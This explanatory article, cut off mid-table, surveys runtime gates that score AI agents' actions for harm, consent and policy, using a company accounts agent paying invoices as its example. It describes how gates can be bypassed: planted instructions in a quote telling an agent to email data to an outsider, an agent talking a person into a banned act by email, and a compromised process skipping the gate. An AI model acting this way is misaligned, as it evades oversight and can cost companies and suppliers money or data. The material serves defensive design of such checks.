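# Risk and consent scoring for releasing, escalating or blocking an AI agent's actions

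## The decision before an agent's output takes effect

Risk and consent scoring is a method for deciding whether to let an AI agent's action take effect. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, scores the proposed action on how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone entitled to consent to it has done so, and how the organisation's rules apply to it. The score helps determine whether the action goes ahead, waits for a person to review it or is blocked. Engineers call the checkpoint where this happens a guard, an interceptor or a gate.

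An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that uses tools such as email, a database or a payment service over several steps to reach a goal. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the better it can adapt and pursue complicated goals in complicated surroundings with little supervision. El Filali and Bedar point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that agents also carry state from one step to the next, so one correct output is poor evidence about the next.

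A reader can throw away a bad draft, but a sent message or completed payment has already changed something outside the system, and asking the model to try again does not undo it. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) requires the server to return a draft and a code giving the reason, instead of executing the action, when an agent requests execution and automatic execution is off.

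One example will serve throughout. A finance manager tells a company's accounts agent: "Clear the overdue supplier invoices." The agent proposes to

- (a) draft a reply to a supplier;
- (b) pay 480 euros to a known supplier;
- (c) pay 48,000 euros to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday;
- (d) send the supplier ledger to an outside auditor.

The draft changes nothing until somebody sends it. The 48,000-euro payment is a hundred times the size of the other one, and a sudden change of bank details is a common sign of invoice fraud. Sending the ledger moves no money, but nobody can undo it once the auditor has read the ledger, and the manager's five words do not mention an auditor.

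### Where the gate sits

An agent acts by emitting a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its arguments, such as a payment service, a payee and an amount. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a design in which the gate receives this message, looks up what kind of capability it would use, and checks a policy before anything reaches the outside world. Irreversible calls go to a person by default, while reversible ones run through a transaction buffer.

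Putting the gate in the right place is difficult because the same act can take different forms. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, observes that publishing company data can appear as a shell command in one system, a tool call in another and a change of session state in a third. A gate that watches only tool calls would miss the shell command. Wang also distinguishes gates that can pause an action from "observe-only" arrangements, which collect evidence afterwards. Both can leave an approval in the log, but only the first can stop an action. If the gate runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised process can also skip the call to it.

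An approval can become invalid before the action takes effect, so the check has to run again just before the effect and after any relevant change. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one at $4,800, but before the money is paid, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs a senior signature. Payment (c) has the same problem if somebody approved that invoice last week, because they approved a transfer to the old account.

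### Release, escalate, block, and what lies between

Releasing an action means letting it take effect, escalating it means holding it for a person's decision, and blocking it means preventing it. Shavit and colleagues already outlined all three in the 2023 OpenAI paper. They proposed that a user should approve actions such as a large irreversible transaction, that some actions, such as controlling weapons, should be off limits entirely, and that an after-the-fact ledger should suffice only for actions that are easier to reverse. They also noted that an agent could get around a ban by emailing a person and talking them into doing the forbidden thing, since sending email is permitted.

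Some later schemes, such as *ToolGuardian* (2026), offer no more outcomes than this, with only allow and block. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that two outcomes are too few and adds six: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The invoice example supports this fairly well, since a gate could defer payment (c) until someone has phoned the supplier on the old number, or modify (d) by removing the bank details from the ledger. Tallam has measured the core policy engine but has not yet run the whole architecture against a live agent benchmark, so the argument for the extra outcomes rests on design reasoning.

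The most common variant is release with a flag. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source gate of the same name that returns one of four verdicts. ALLOW and WARN both release the action, REVIEW sends it to a person or a second policy, and BLOCK stops it. The verdict is REVIEW if the gate fails or cannot reach the language model it consults on hard cases. If no rule matches and the gate detects no risk pattern, the default is ALLOW, though an operator can change that.

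Another option is to rewrite the output. In *GuardianAgent*, Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a privacy gate for text leaving a web browser. The gate allows the text, blocks it or rewrites it at one of five strengths, from masking a few names to rephrasing the whole passage.

A gate can also send an action back to the agent to reconsider. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit in the user's request, such as a named recipient or a spending cap. It also counts tool calls, write operations and tokens, and compares the totals with past tasks of the same type. Above the 95th percentile, the gate holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. *Think Before You Act* (2026) likewise feeds the result of a probability check back to the agent so that it can revise. This is much weaker than escalation because the same model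 proposes and reconsiders the action. In RATION, each interruption for reconsideration also multiplies the relevant threshold by 1.5, which makes it easier for an agent that persists to continue. Du and colleagues note that a deployer could send these cases to the user instead.

The comparison below also includes *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which uses seven outcomes, and *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), which uses the basic three. Commercial products vary in the same way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms, lists four administrator settings for the coding tool Cursor, one of which requires a stronger form of approval ("step-up").

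| Scheme | Lets the action through | Holds or changes it | Stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolGuardian* | allow | none | block |
| *Agent Control Protocol* | approve | escalate | deny |
| Yang, AgentTrust | allow, warn | review | block |
| Yang and colleagues, GuardianAgent | allow | rewrite the text | deny |
| Du and colleagues, RATION | allow | ask the agent to reconsider | block |
| Qin and colleagues, AIRGuard | allow, audit | ask the user, inspect, sandbox, quarantine | block |
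| Tallam, five-plane architecture | allow | pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer | deny, or roll back after the effect |
| Cursor, administrator settings | allow, warn | require step-up | deny |

### Three questions that do not answer each other

Whichever outcomes a gate has, it must assess materiality, consent and whether the organisation's rules allow the action. Materiality is how bad an error would be, including how far anyone could undo the damage. Consent means that someone entitled to agree to the action did agree to it. Small changes to the invoice example show why one of these assessments can't replace another.

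Suppose the agent pays the known supplier 480 euros for an invoice due next month, and company policy forbids paying early. Materiality is low because the possible harm is slight, since the right creditor gets the right sum a few weeks too soon. But the payment still lacks both consent and permission, because the manager asked only for overdue invoices to be paid and the policy forbids early payment.

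If the manager reviews payment (c) and approves it, the payment has consent. But the possible loss is still 48,000 euros, and the payment still doesn't meet the rule that a second person must verify any new bank details.

Or suppose the rules let the accounts department share records with the company's appointed auditor, and the address in (d) is the auditor's. Sending the ledger would then comply with the rules, but nobody asked for it to be sent, and it contains every supplier's bank details.

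The (d) case resembles one that Du and colleagues use. A user asks an agent to process a quote and acknowledge it to a named person, but the quote contains planted instructions to email it to an external auditor. Qin and colleagues use the term "authority confusion" for the general failure, in which the agent takes something it has read as permission to act. An email address can be valid and appear in a relevant document without belonging to an authorised recipient. In AIRGuard, a risk estimate can therefore make the treatment of an action stricter, but a low estimate cannot authorise an action that the user's task, the policy or explicit consent does not cover.

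Three other proposals, which exist only as designs, also keep the questions separate. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the risk score decides only whether an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval or logging, and it must not replace fixed checks for non-negotiable limits. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) sets separate thresholds for confidence, risk and authority, so a very confident system without authority still has to escalate or abstain. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) combines several risk factors into one weighted score but separately checks whether the action fits the authorised task.

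### Thresholds and errors

A threshold is the score at which the gate's decision changes. In *Agent Control Protocol*, for example, the score is the sum of points for the type of action, the resource, the context, the agent's recent history and any anomalies, capped at 100. At the standard autonomy level, a score of 39 or less means approval, 40 to 69 means escalation, and 70 or more means denial. A recent denial adds 20 points, so an action that would have scored 25 and been approved scores 45 and is escalated to a person.

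Wherever its thresholds are set, the gate can make two kinds of error. The **miss rate** is the share of dangerous actions it releases, and the **false-block rate** is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The **catch rate** is the share of escalated dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. Suppose a gate receives 100 dangerous actions, releases 5, blocks 60 and escalates 35. If the reviewer stops 28 of those 35, the miss rate is 5% and the catch rate is 80%. Twelve dangerous actions take effect, 5 released by the gate and 7 approved by the reviewer.

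Yang's results show that a gate can avoid one type of error completely while making the other most of the time. On 300 test scenarios, a list of 50 forbidden text patterns flagged no harmless actions but missed 88.4% of the dangerous ones. NeMo Guardrails, a chatbot toolkit that Yang adapted to the job, missed no dangerous actions but flagged 96.2% of the harmless ones. AgentTrust's own rules flagged 2.3% of harmless actions and missed 5.4% of dangerous ones. Adding a language model as a second check cut the misses to 0.8% but raised the false alarms to 9.0%, which means 6 fewer misses among 129 dangerous actions and 9 more false alarms among 133 harmless ones. Overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.0%, but the less accurate version may well be better for an agent that moves money.

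These figures need some care, partly because Yang both built the gate and labelled the scenarios. The false-alarm figure counts any verdict other than ALLOW, including warnings that let the action run, so it may overstate the true false-block rate. No scenario has REVIEW as its correct answer, so the benchmark barely tests escalation.

The proportion of false alarms also depends on how many actions are dangerous. In Yang's second, larger benchmark, 344 of 630 scenarios are dangerous, a share deliberately set high to stress the blocking path. AgentTrust's rules flagged 2.1% of the harmless actions there and missed 6.4% of the dangerous ones. If those rates held for 10,000 actions of which 100 were dangerous, the gate would raise about 208 false alarms and 94 correct ones, so roughly seven in ten alarms would concern a harmless action.

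### Whether any score joins the three parts

No tested standard score combines materiality, consent and rules. The closest formula is probably the one in GuardianAgent, where Yang and colleagues compute risk as R = L × S × T, limited to the range from 0 to 1. L is the likelihood that the action violates the destination site's privacy policy, and T adjusts for how transparent that policy is. S is the sensitivity of the data, adjusted for the recipient, the purpose and the "action basis", meaning whether the user started the transfer, the service routinely needed it, or a script ran it in the background.

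That combines a rule, a measure of harm and a rough stand-in for consent in one number. The stand-in is rough because a person who pastes text into a form has started the action without agreeing that an advertising network may have the text. The gate covers only personal data leaving a browser, and it cannot escalate a case to a person. In one test, the researchers ran the same 200 texts through different contexts with L fixed at 0.7. When a user pasted the texts into a site for its core function, the mean score was 0.119 and the gate released them all. When a background script sent them to an advertising network under a vague policy, the mean was 0.909 and the gate blocked 99.5%. This confirms that the formula responds to context as its designers intended, but they chose the multipliers, so it is not evidence that the decisions were right. They do report good agreement with expert risk ratings,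 on a set they describe as small.

AIRGuard checks whether the task, the policy or explicit consent covers an action, then labels the action's risk as low, ambiguous or high. In tests by Qin and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it cut the success rate on a benchmark of agent attacks from 36.3% to 5.5%. But the coverage check treats consent and policy as alternative sources of the same authority. The experiments also counted successful attacks and completed tasks, so they do not show how often AIRGuard judged consent correctly.

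Other work addresses risk and consent separately. The benchmark in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) labels each tool call allow, ask or deny according to whether it stays within what the user agreed to. Its labels come from a simulated consent process and don't measure how much harm a mistake would do. AgentTrust's labelling guide covers reversibility, reach and credentials, but not whether anyone agreed to the action. RATION enforces the limits a user spells out, and it lowered attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of its four benchmarks. Its other risk measures only count calls and tokens, so a payment of 48,000 euros to a fraudster counts as one call.

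## How much a wrong action would matter

The term "materiality" comes from accounting, where it separates errors that a company must correct from errors it can leave alone. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that an omitted fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably think it important when deciding how to vote. Auditors often used 5% of a figure such as profit as a rule-of-thumb threshold. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, warned in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999) that a smaller error can still be material, such as one that turns a reported loss into a profit or hides an unlawful transaction.

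The accounting test for materiality concerns information, but it also works fairly well for the actions a gate screens. An action is material if a reasonable person who knew what could go wrong would stop to check it first. As in accounting, materiality depends only partly on the amount of money, and it also depends on whose decision counts.

### From company accounts to bank supervision

Bank supervisors applied the idea to models in 2011, when the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance stating that a model's risk grows with its complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and its potential impact. Banks therefore began to rate whole models rather than single errors, as accountants had done.

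The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, takes a similar approach to AI. Its recommendations to banks, which Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence* summarises, divide risk materiality into impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the effect on the customer, the bank and other stakeholders. Complexity concerns the model or system, and Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) gives opacity and data problems as examples. Reliance is how far the bank depends on the AI, including the AI's autonomy and the degree of human involvement. The press release for MAS's draft guidelines, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), keeps all three.

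Only impact measures how much harm a mistake would do. Complexity affects how likely a mistake is, and reliance affects how likely somebody is to catch it. Combining the three makes sense for a supervisor deciding how closely a bank should watch a system. But a gate that checks a single payment needs a separate measure of harm, because the most a 480-euro payment can lose is the same whether the model making it is opaque or transparent.

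MAS issued its final AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* explains that the earlier date applies to oversight and risk-management systems and the later one to controls over the AI life cycle. The guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

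Under the final version, institutions should consider the consequences of poor performance and the autonomy they have given the system. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the company, its customers or other stakeholders, as in proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. These examples are kinds of use, and the accounts agent in the invoice example both drafts emails and pays suppliers, so it does not fit neatly into one.

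### What goes into the harm

**The size of the loss** is how much somebody would lose if the action were wrong, which may differ from the invoice amount. If payment (c) goes to a fraudster, the company still owes the real supplier, so it loses the full 48,000 euros. If the agent pays invoice (b) twice, the company is short 480 euros until the supplier refunds it.

**Reversibility** is too crude as a yes-or-no label. It should reflect how much of the loss somebody could recover, how quickly they would have to act and what recovery would cost. These depend on the recipient as well as the tool. A bank transfer is hard to recall, but a known supplier can credit a mistaken 480 euros against the next invoice, while a fraudster will probably empty the account.

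**Number of people affected.** If the ledger in (d) reaches the wrong person, the company may have to warn every supplier, even if nobody steals anything.

The harm from disclosing sensitive data depends on who receives it. Sending bank details to an appointed auditor bound by confidentiality does little harm, but sending them to someone who forges invoices could do a great deal. Sensitivity is also the hardest factor to put a monetary value on, since people can object to a disclosure that never costs them money.

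**Who bears the harm.** A loss of 5,000 euros may be a nuisance for a large company and a month's income for a sole trader. Whoever rates the action usually works for the company that wants it done, and can easily underestimate losses to anyone else.

These parts overlap, so scoring each one and adding up the results is risky. The ledger is sensitive largely because a leak could cost suppliers money, so separate points for sensitivity, number of people and size of loss would count the same theft three times. The parts work better as a checklist for a single estimate of the harm that would remain after a realistic attempt to undo the action.

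### Rating an agent and rating an action

IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy paper on AI in banking, argues that agents move the main risk from wrong content to wrong actions. It recommends that risk managers use criteria such as transaction value, customer impact, regulatory sensitivity and uncertainty to define when a person must step in. Transaction value can differ between two actions by the same agent, but banks often rate a system once, when it enters their inventory.

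Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give an explicit formula for rating an agent in this way. It has three inputs:

- **Impact (I)** runs from 1 to 10 and stands for the greatest financial or operational harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do. An agent that only retrieves information gets 1, and one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker gets 5. An agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation gets 10. The business owner assigns the number and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.
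- **Autonomy (A)** runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 2, a person can intervene before a timeout, at 3 a person reviews the logs daily, and at 4 a person handles only exceptions. At 5, nobody reviews individual actions.
- **Weighted tool complexity (T)** is a sum over the agent's registered tools, with a cap of 20. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5 and one that reads an external service adds 1. A tool that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, adds 5.

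The formula joins them as follows:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring 28.5 or more are in tier 1, those scoring at least 15.2 are in tier 2, and the rest are in tier 3. The tier determines how much testing an agent needs before it can run. Tier 1 agents face tests with planted malicious instructions and with extreme values in tool calls, while tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs.

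Suppose the accounts agent has an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 4. It can query invoices (0.5), look up an external company register (1), save drafts (2.5), send email (5) and make payments (5), so T is 14. Its score is 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 14 = 22.4, which puts it in tier 2. But the score is the same whether the agent drafts a reply to a supplier or sends 48,000 euros to a new account.

This is consistent with the scheme, because Narayanan and Nagaraj describe the tier as a static property of the agent's design and use a separate status to suspend an agent at runtime. A gate therefore cannot use the tier to tell action (a) from action (c). It needs details of the action itself, such as the amount, the payee and the date the bank details changed.

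The cap on T is needed because a large number of low-risk tools could otherwise put an agent in too high a tier. A log indexer in the paper's inventory, with 60 read-only tools, would score 32 if the formula just added the tool weights to I × A. That is above the scheme's actual tier 1 cutoff of 28.5. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in tier 3. Narayanan and Nagaraj conclude that a large number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but this is true only when impact and autonomy are low. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 before counting tools, which is tier 3. Fourteen tools that read internal data add 2.8 and raise it to 15.4, which is tier 2. Seven of the 17 agents in the paper's inventory would drop a tier without the tool term.

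The treatment of oversight is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse the score in a gate. An agent whose every action needs approval has an autonomy of 1, so it can't score above 14 and always falls in tier 3, however much damage its actions could do. If a gate released those actions because the score was low, it would remove the approval that made the score low. The top of the impact scale also assumes that no person confirms the action, so the formula counts oversight twice.

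Narayanan and Nagaraj have not tested the score on real cases. They simulated an inventory of 17 agents, made one fail and traced which others depended on it. They also tested a monitor for changes in the agents' stated reasoning. Neither exercise compared the scores with actual losses, so there is no evidence yet that tier 1 agents do more harm than tier 2 agents. They say they chose the cap of 20 for the simulation, and that anyone deploying the score would have to calibrate the cap against operating data.

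### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Impact in this formula is a rank. A 10 means more potential harm than a 5, but not necessarily twice as much, and it could mean a thousand times as much. Multiplying by the rank treats a 10 as exactly twice as harmful as a 5.

Multiplying impact by autonomy can go wrong, as two agents in the paper's inventory show. The position limit monitor has an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 4, and the counterparty exposure calculator has an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 3. Their products are 28 and 24, so the monitor ranks as riskier. Suppose each step up the impact scale doubles the possible loss. If the monitor could lose 1 million euros, the calculator could lose 2 million, and multiplying these losses by autonomy gives 4 million for the monitor and 6 million for the calculator. The calculator now ranks as riskier, although nobody has changed any judgement about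 which agent could do more harm.

Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known case against this kind of arithmetic in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, where each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox compared these ratings with expected loss, which is likelihood times severity in real units. He found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that they gave the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

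His most damaging result concerns hazards that are either frequent and mild or rare and severe. In a two-by-two matrix where likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, a hazard is rated low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if exactly one is above it. A hazard with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is rated low, and its expected loss is 0.14. A hazard with likelihood 0.10 and severity 0.65 is rated medium, but its expected loss is only 0.065. If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, as in both examples, every low hazard has a higher expected loss than every medium one, so choosing at random would do better than following the matrix.

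Agent actions probably show this pattern often. Mistakes in drafts are common and do little harm, while large payments rarely go wrong, partly because companies check them more. The formula in *Recursive Governance* multiplies harm by autonomy rather than by likelihood, so Cox's figures don't apply to it directly, but it multiplies ranks in the same way.

The replies to Cox mostly accept his mathematics and try to improve the risk matrix. In *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), E. S. Levine proposed logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor such as ten. This gives ranks a definite meaning and handles risks of very different sizes much better. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, users should add these ranks instead of multiplying them. Nijs Jan Duijm, in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), also kept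 the matrix but recommended more careful scales, and suggested a diagram with continuous axes as an alternative. Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and clearly explaining the judgements behind the ratings.

Better scales do not make people agree on the ratings, though. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt asked people to rate hazards in public leisure activities. People gave the same hazard widely different ratings, even after long reflection. A matrix can still be a decent way to start a discussion when data are scarce, but that defence is weaker for an automatic gate, which acts on the rating without any discussion. The same caution applies to Anthropic's 0 to 10 harm scale.

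The alternative is to estimate the loss in money. Suppose the company could recover 90% of a mistaken 480-euro payment but only 20% of a fraudulent 48,000-euro one. The remaining losses are 48 euros and 38,400 euros, a ratio of 800 to 1. Somebody rating the same payments from 1 to 10 might give them 2 and 8. The company can also compare a loss in money with the cost of a check. If errors are rare, a ten-minute phone call to the supplier is clearly too expensive for the smaller payment, but it is cheap relative to the possible loss on the larger one.

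The recovery rates here are assumptions, and estimates in money can look more precise than they are. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, especially for leaked data. An estimate of 5,000 to 50,000 euros still shows what the estimator believes, and somebody can later check it against real losses, which isn't possible with a score of 7 unless the scale defines it. For harms with no sensible price, such as exposing somebody's medical history, a written category with examples is probably better than a money estimate or a score, as long as nobody uses it in a multiplication.

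### Small sums, enabling steps and outsiders

The definition so far assumes that a gate can judge each action separately, which doesn't work well when harm builds up over several actions. A hundred payments of 480 euros add up to 48,000 euros, but a gate that assesses them one at a time would treat each as a small loss. Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 addresses the same problem in accounting by requiring companies to consider misstatements together as well as individually.

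The total matters more when the payments could all be wrong for the same reason. If each of the hundred payments has an independent 1% chance of error, the company should expect about one bad payment and a loss of 480 euros. If they all depend on the same exchange rate or supplier list, one mistake can make them all wrong. A gate should therefore keep a running total for payments that share a payee, a source of data or an instruction, and rate the next payment by how much the company could lose on the whole group. This also makes it harder to lower a large payment's score by splitting it.

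An action can also make later harm possible without doing any harm itself. Suppose the agent followed an emailed instruction to change the bank details in (c). The change would move no money, and anyone could reverse it in a minute, but it would make a payment to the fraudster look like a routine payment to a known supplier. IBM Promontory says more generally that small errors in an agent's reasoning can compound over several steps.

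A workable rule is to add later harm to a step's score when the step removes or weakens a check that would otherwise catch that harm, as changing bank details does. Adding the worst possible outcome to every step would be useless, because it would also count against reading an invoice, which is a step towards paying it but weakens no check. Changing bank details matters less for as long as a second person actually verifies new details before every payment.

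*Recursive Governance* applies a version of this idea to whole agents. When one agent fails its tests, the inventory blocks every agent that depends on its output, directly or indirectly. In the simulation, one failure blocked six other agents and left ten running. This limits the spread of a known failure, but it would not help with the changed bank details, where the agent may have passed every test and relied on a false email.

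A test taken from accounting, based on what matters to shareholders, counts a supplier's loss only if it returns to the company as a fine, a lawsuit or lost business. The impact score of Narayanan and Nagaraj could have a similar weakness, because the business owner assigns it and its definition does not specify whose harm counts. The MAS guidelines are better here because they include customers and other stakeholders. For a gate, the reasonable person in the test should include the people who would bear the loss. A supplier would want somebody to check the address before the ledger left the company, even if the company had nothing to lose.

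### Rating the four invoice actions

The ratings below assume a medium-sized company and a ledger with 200 suppliers. They describe how much harm the action would do if it were wrong, not how likely it is to be wrong.

| Action | What could go wrong | Who would bear it | Can anyone undo it? | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Draft a reply | Wrong facts or tone in an unsent text | Nobody yet | Yes, by deleting it | Negligible |
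| (b) Pay 480 euros to a known supplier | Duplicate or mistaken payment | The company | Mostly, through a refund or credit | Low, about 50 euros after recovery |
| (c) Pay 48,000 euros to changed bank details | Payment to a fraudster | The company, and the supplier through late payment | Perhaps a small part, if the bank acts quickly | High, about 38,000 euros after recovery |
| (d) Send the ledger to an outside auditor | Bank details reach the wrong person | Up to 200 suppliers, and the company | No, once somebody has read it | High, but uncertain |

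The rating for (a) holds only if sending the reply is a separate action that goes through the gate again. If the email system sends drafts automatically after an hour, the gate should rate the draft as a sent message.

Action (d) is the hardest to rate. The loss could be zero, if the wrong recipient deleted the file. But if four of the 200 suppliers each lost 5,000 euros to forged invoices, the total would be 20,000 euros, plus the cost of warning the other 196. A rating based only on money leaving the company's account would be zero for (d), the same as for the draft. Removing the bank details first would bring the rating for (d) much closer to that for (b), though the recipient would still learn who the suppliers are and how much the company owes them.

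## What counts as consent to an agent's action

A materiality rating does not show whether anyone agreed to the action. The best-developed tests of consent come from medical ethics and data-protection law. These tests concern people deciding about their own bodies or data, so they need some adapting for a manager who directs a company's software.

### The conditions of valid consent

In medical ethics, consent follows from respect for autonomy, meaning a person's right to make informed decisions about what happens to them. Beauchamp and Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is the standard account. In data protection, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. Together these sources give five conditions:

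- Informed: the person knows the facts that would matter to the decision. A manager who approves payment (c) without knowing that the bank details changed yesterday doesn't meet this condition.
- Specific: the agreement is to this action, or to a class of actions that clearly includes it.
- Free: the person can refuse without unreasonable cost.
- Competent: the person can understand the decision and, in an organisation, has the power to make it. A trainee may understand a 48,000-euro payment perfectly well and still have no power to approve it.
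- Revocable: the person can change their mind, and doing so has an effect.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) covers agents that act inside a person's online accounts and applies similar conditions in more detail. The user should know which agent gets access, to what data and for how long, and which actions need separate confirmation. Permission for one task should not be treated as general permission, and the user can't give an agent rights they don't have.

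Few ordinary instructions meet all these conditions. "Clear the overdue supplier invoices" gives no amounts, payees or end date, and a gate that required all of them would escalate almost everything. A gate works better if it looks for defects that could have changed the person's answer. The manager who gave this instruction probably wouldn't care which day the agent pays 480 euros, but she would care if the money went to a new bank account.

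### Authority, preference and clicks

Authority is the power to decide, and consent is a use of that power. The finance manager may have authority to approve payments up to 50,000 euros, but she hasn't consented to payment (c) until she agrees to it. The agent's access to the bank is not consent either. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) argues that permissions, vetoes and default settings are evidence of who controls an outcome, but that none of them alone is evidence that anyone agreed to it.

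Preference is what somebody wants, whether or not they have agreed to anything. A model could correctly predict from past approvals that the manager would say yes, even though she hasn't said it. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) uses "fabrication" for cases where a robot infers consent and other robots then act on it as if the person had given it. Emergency medicine relies on presumed consent when the patient can't answer and waiting could do serious harm, but neither condition usually applies to a supplier invoice.

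A recorded click can be weak evidence of consent, because people often click without reading carefully. Of the 16 people screened for the user study in *Options, Not Clicks*, only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, describes clicks and form entries as a clear, auditable grant of intent, unlike the emails, voice commands and scanned documents that agents have to interpret. That is a fair description of the input software receives, but it assumes more care than many users take. In its 2019 *Planet49* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, even if the user then presses the button to continue.

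Farzulla explains that a yes-or-no entry in the record can show that someone authorised an action, but not whether they did so enthusiastically, reluctantly or because all their options were unacceptable. Someone who picks the less harmful of two options has authorised that choice without agreeing to the removal of any others. If a prompt offers only "pay now" and "pay in an hour", a click on either button is poor evidence that the manager wanted to pay at all. A right of veto is also of little use if the deadline passes before anyone can exercise it.

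### Whether consent can be scored

Farzulla treats each person's consent as present or absent. The principle in the paper's title is that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, with each person's standing weighted by their stake in the outcome. For a decision that affects several people, the consenting share is

q = (total stake of those who consented) / (total stake of everyone affected)

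The decision counts as authorised if q, the share of the total stake held by people who said yes, reaches a threshold θ. The axiom sets θ at 1, so a refusal by anyone with a stake, however small, defeats the decision. Lower values describe majority votes, which Farzulla regards as relaxations of the axiom. Each person still counts as a yes or a no, so q is not a degree of consent. Farzulla also defines a graded measure of each person's influence on the outcome, calls it "effective voice" and warns against relabelling it consent.

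The argument for scoring consent is that a gate rarely has a clear yes or no to the exact action. It has a general instruction, last month's approvals and perhaps a policy, which suggest that the manager agreed more strongly to some actions than to others. Treating all such evidence as no consent would send almost every action to a person, while treating it as full consent would release the ledger in (d).

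These positions are compatible, because a fact can be all-or-nothing while the evidence for it comes in degrees. A doctor can be 80% sure that a bone is broken, even though the bone is either broken or not. On this reading, a consent score of 0.9 means that valid consent covers about nine in ten of the actions that get this score. Farzulla also allows for uncertainty, and recommends calculating q twice, counting all missing answers first as yes and then as no. But under the unanimity rule, consent can't be verified while any answer is unknown.

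The remaining disagreement is whether a gate may act on consent it hasn't verified. Ordinary delegation depends on this, because an assistant who checked every detail would save no time. But a gate that releases actions at a score of 0.95 can be expected to act without consent in about one in twenty of them, and a high average accuracy is a poor justification to the person whose decision it was. Some unverified consent seems acceptable for a 480-euro invoice, but much less for the ledger.

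If the score is the probability that consent is valid, averaging the conditions also gives the wrong result. Suppose a grader is 95% sure of each of the five conditions. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%, but the average is 95%. The error is larger when somebody has withdrawn consent. If the other four conditions certainly hold, the average is 80%, but the probability of valid consent is zero.

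A single number also hides the reason for a low score. Farzulla distinguishes a refusal, missing or unreliable evidence, and genuine consent that somebody has stretched beyond its purpose, time limit or permitted delegation. He warns against pooling them into a generic "low consent" score. Three payments could all score 0.2 and need different treatment. If the manager refused the first, the agent should drop it. If her reply to the second is missing, somebody should look for it. If the third exceeds the limit she set, somebody can ask her to raise the limit. A gate should store the reason with the score.

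Sometimes there is no fact about consent for the probability to estimate. For example, the manager may never have thought about an invoice that is overdue but in dispute. A grader could estimate what she would say if asked, but that would only predict her preference, so the honest course is to ask her.

Farzulla's argument is conceptual. The paper's experiments use simulated agents and record no acts of consent, so they can't show how well any method of judging consent works.

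### Ordering the evidence

The table orders the evidence from the strongest support for consent to the strongest evidence against it.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request for this act | "Pay this 480-euro invoice to the account on file" | The manager may lack a relevant fact or exceed her own limit |
| Standing mandate | "Pay known suppliers' invoices under 500 euros when they fall due" | It may have expired, or circumstances may have changed |
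| Approval of a similar act | She approved the same supplier's invoice last month | The difference between the two may matter |
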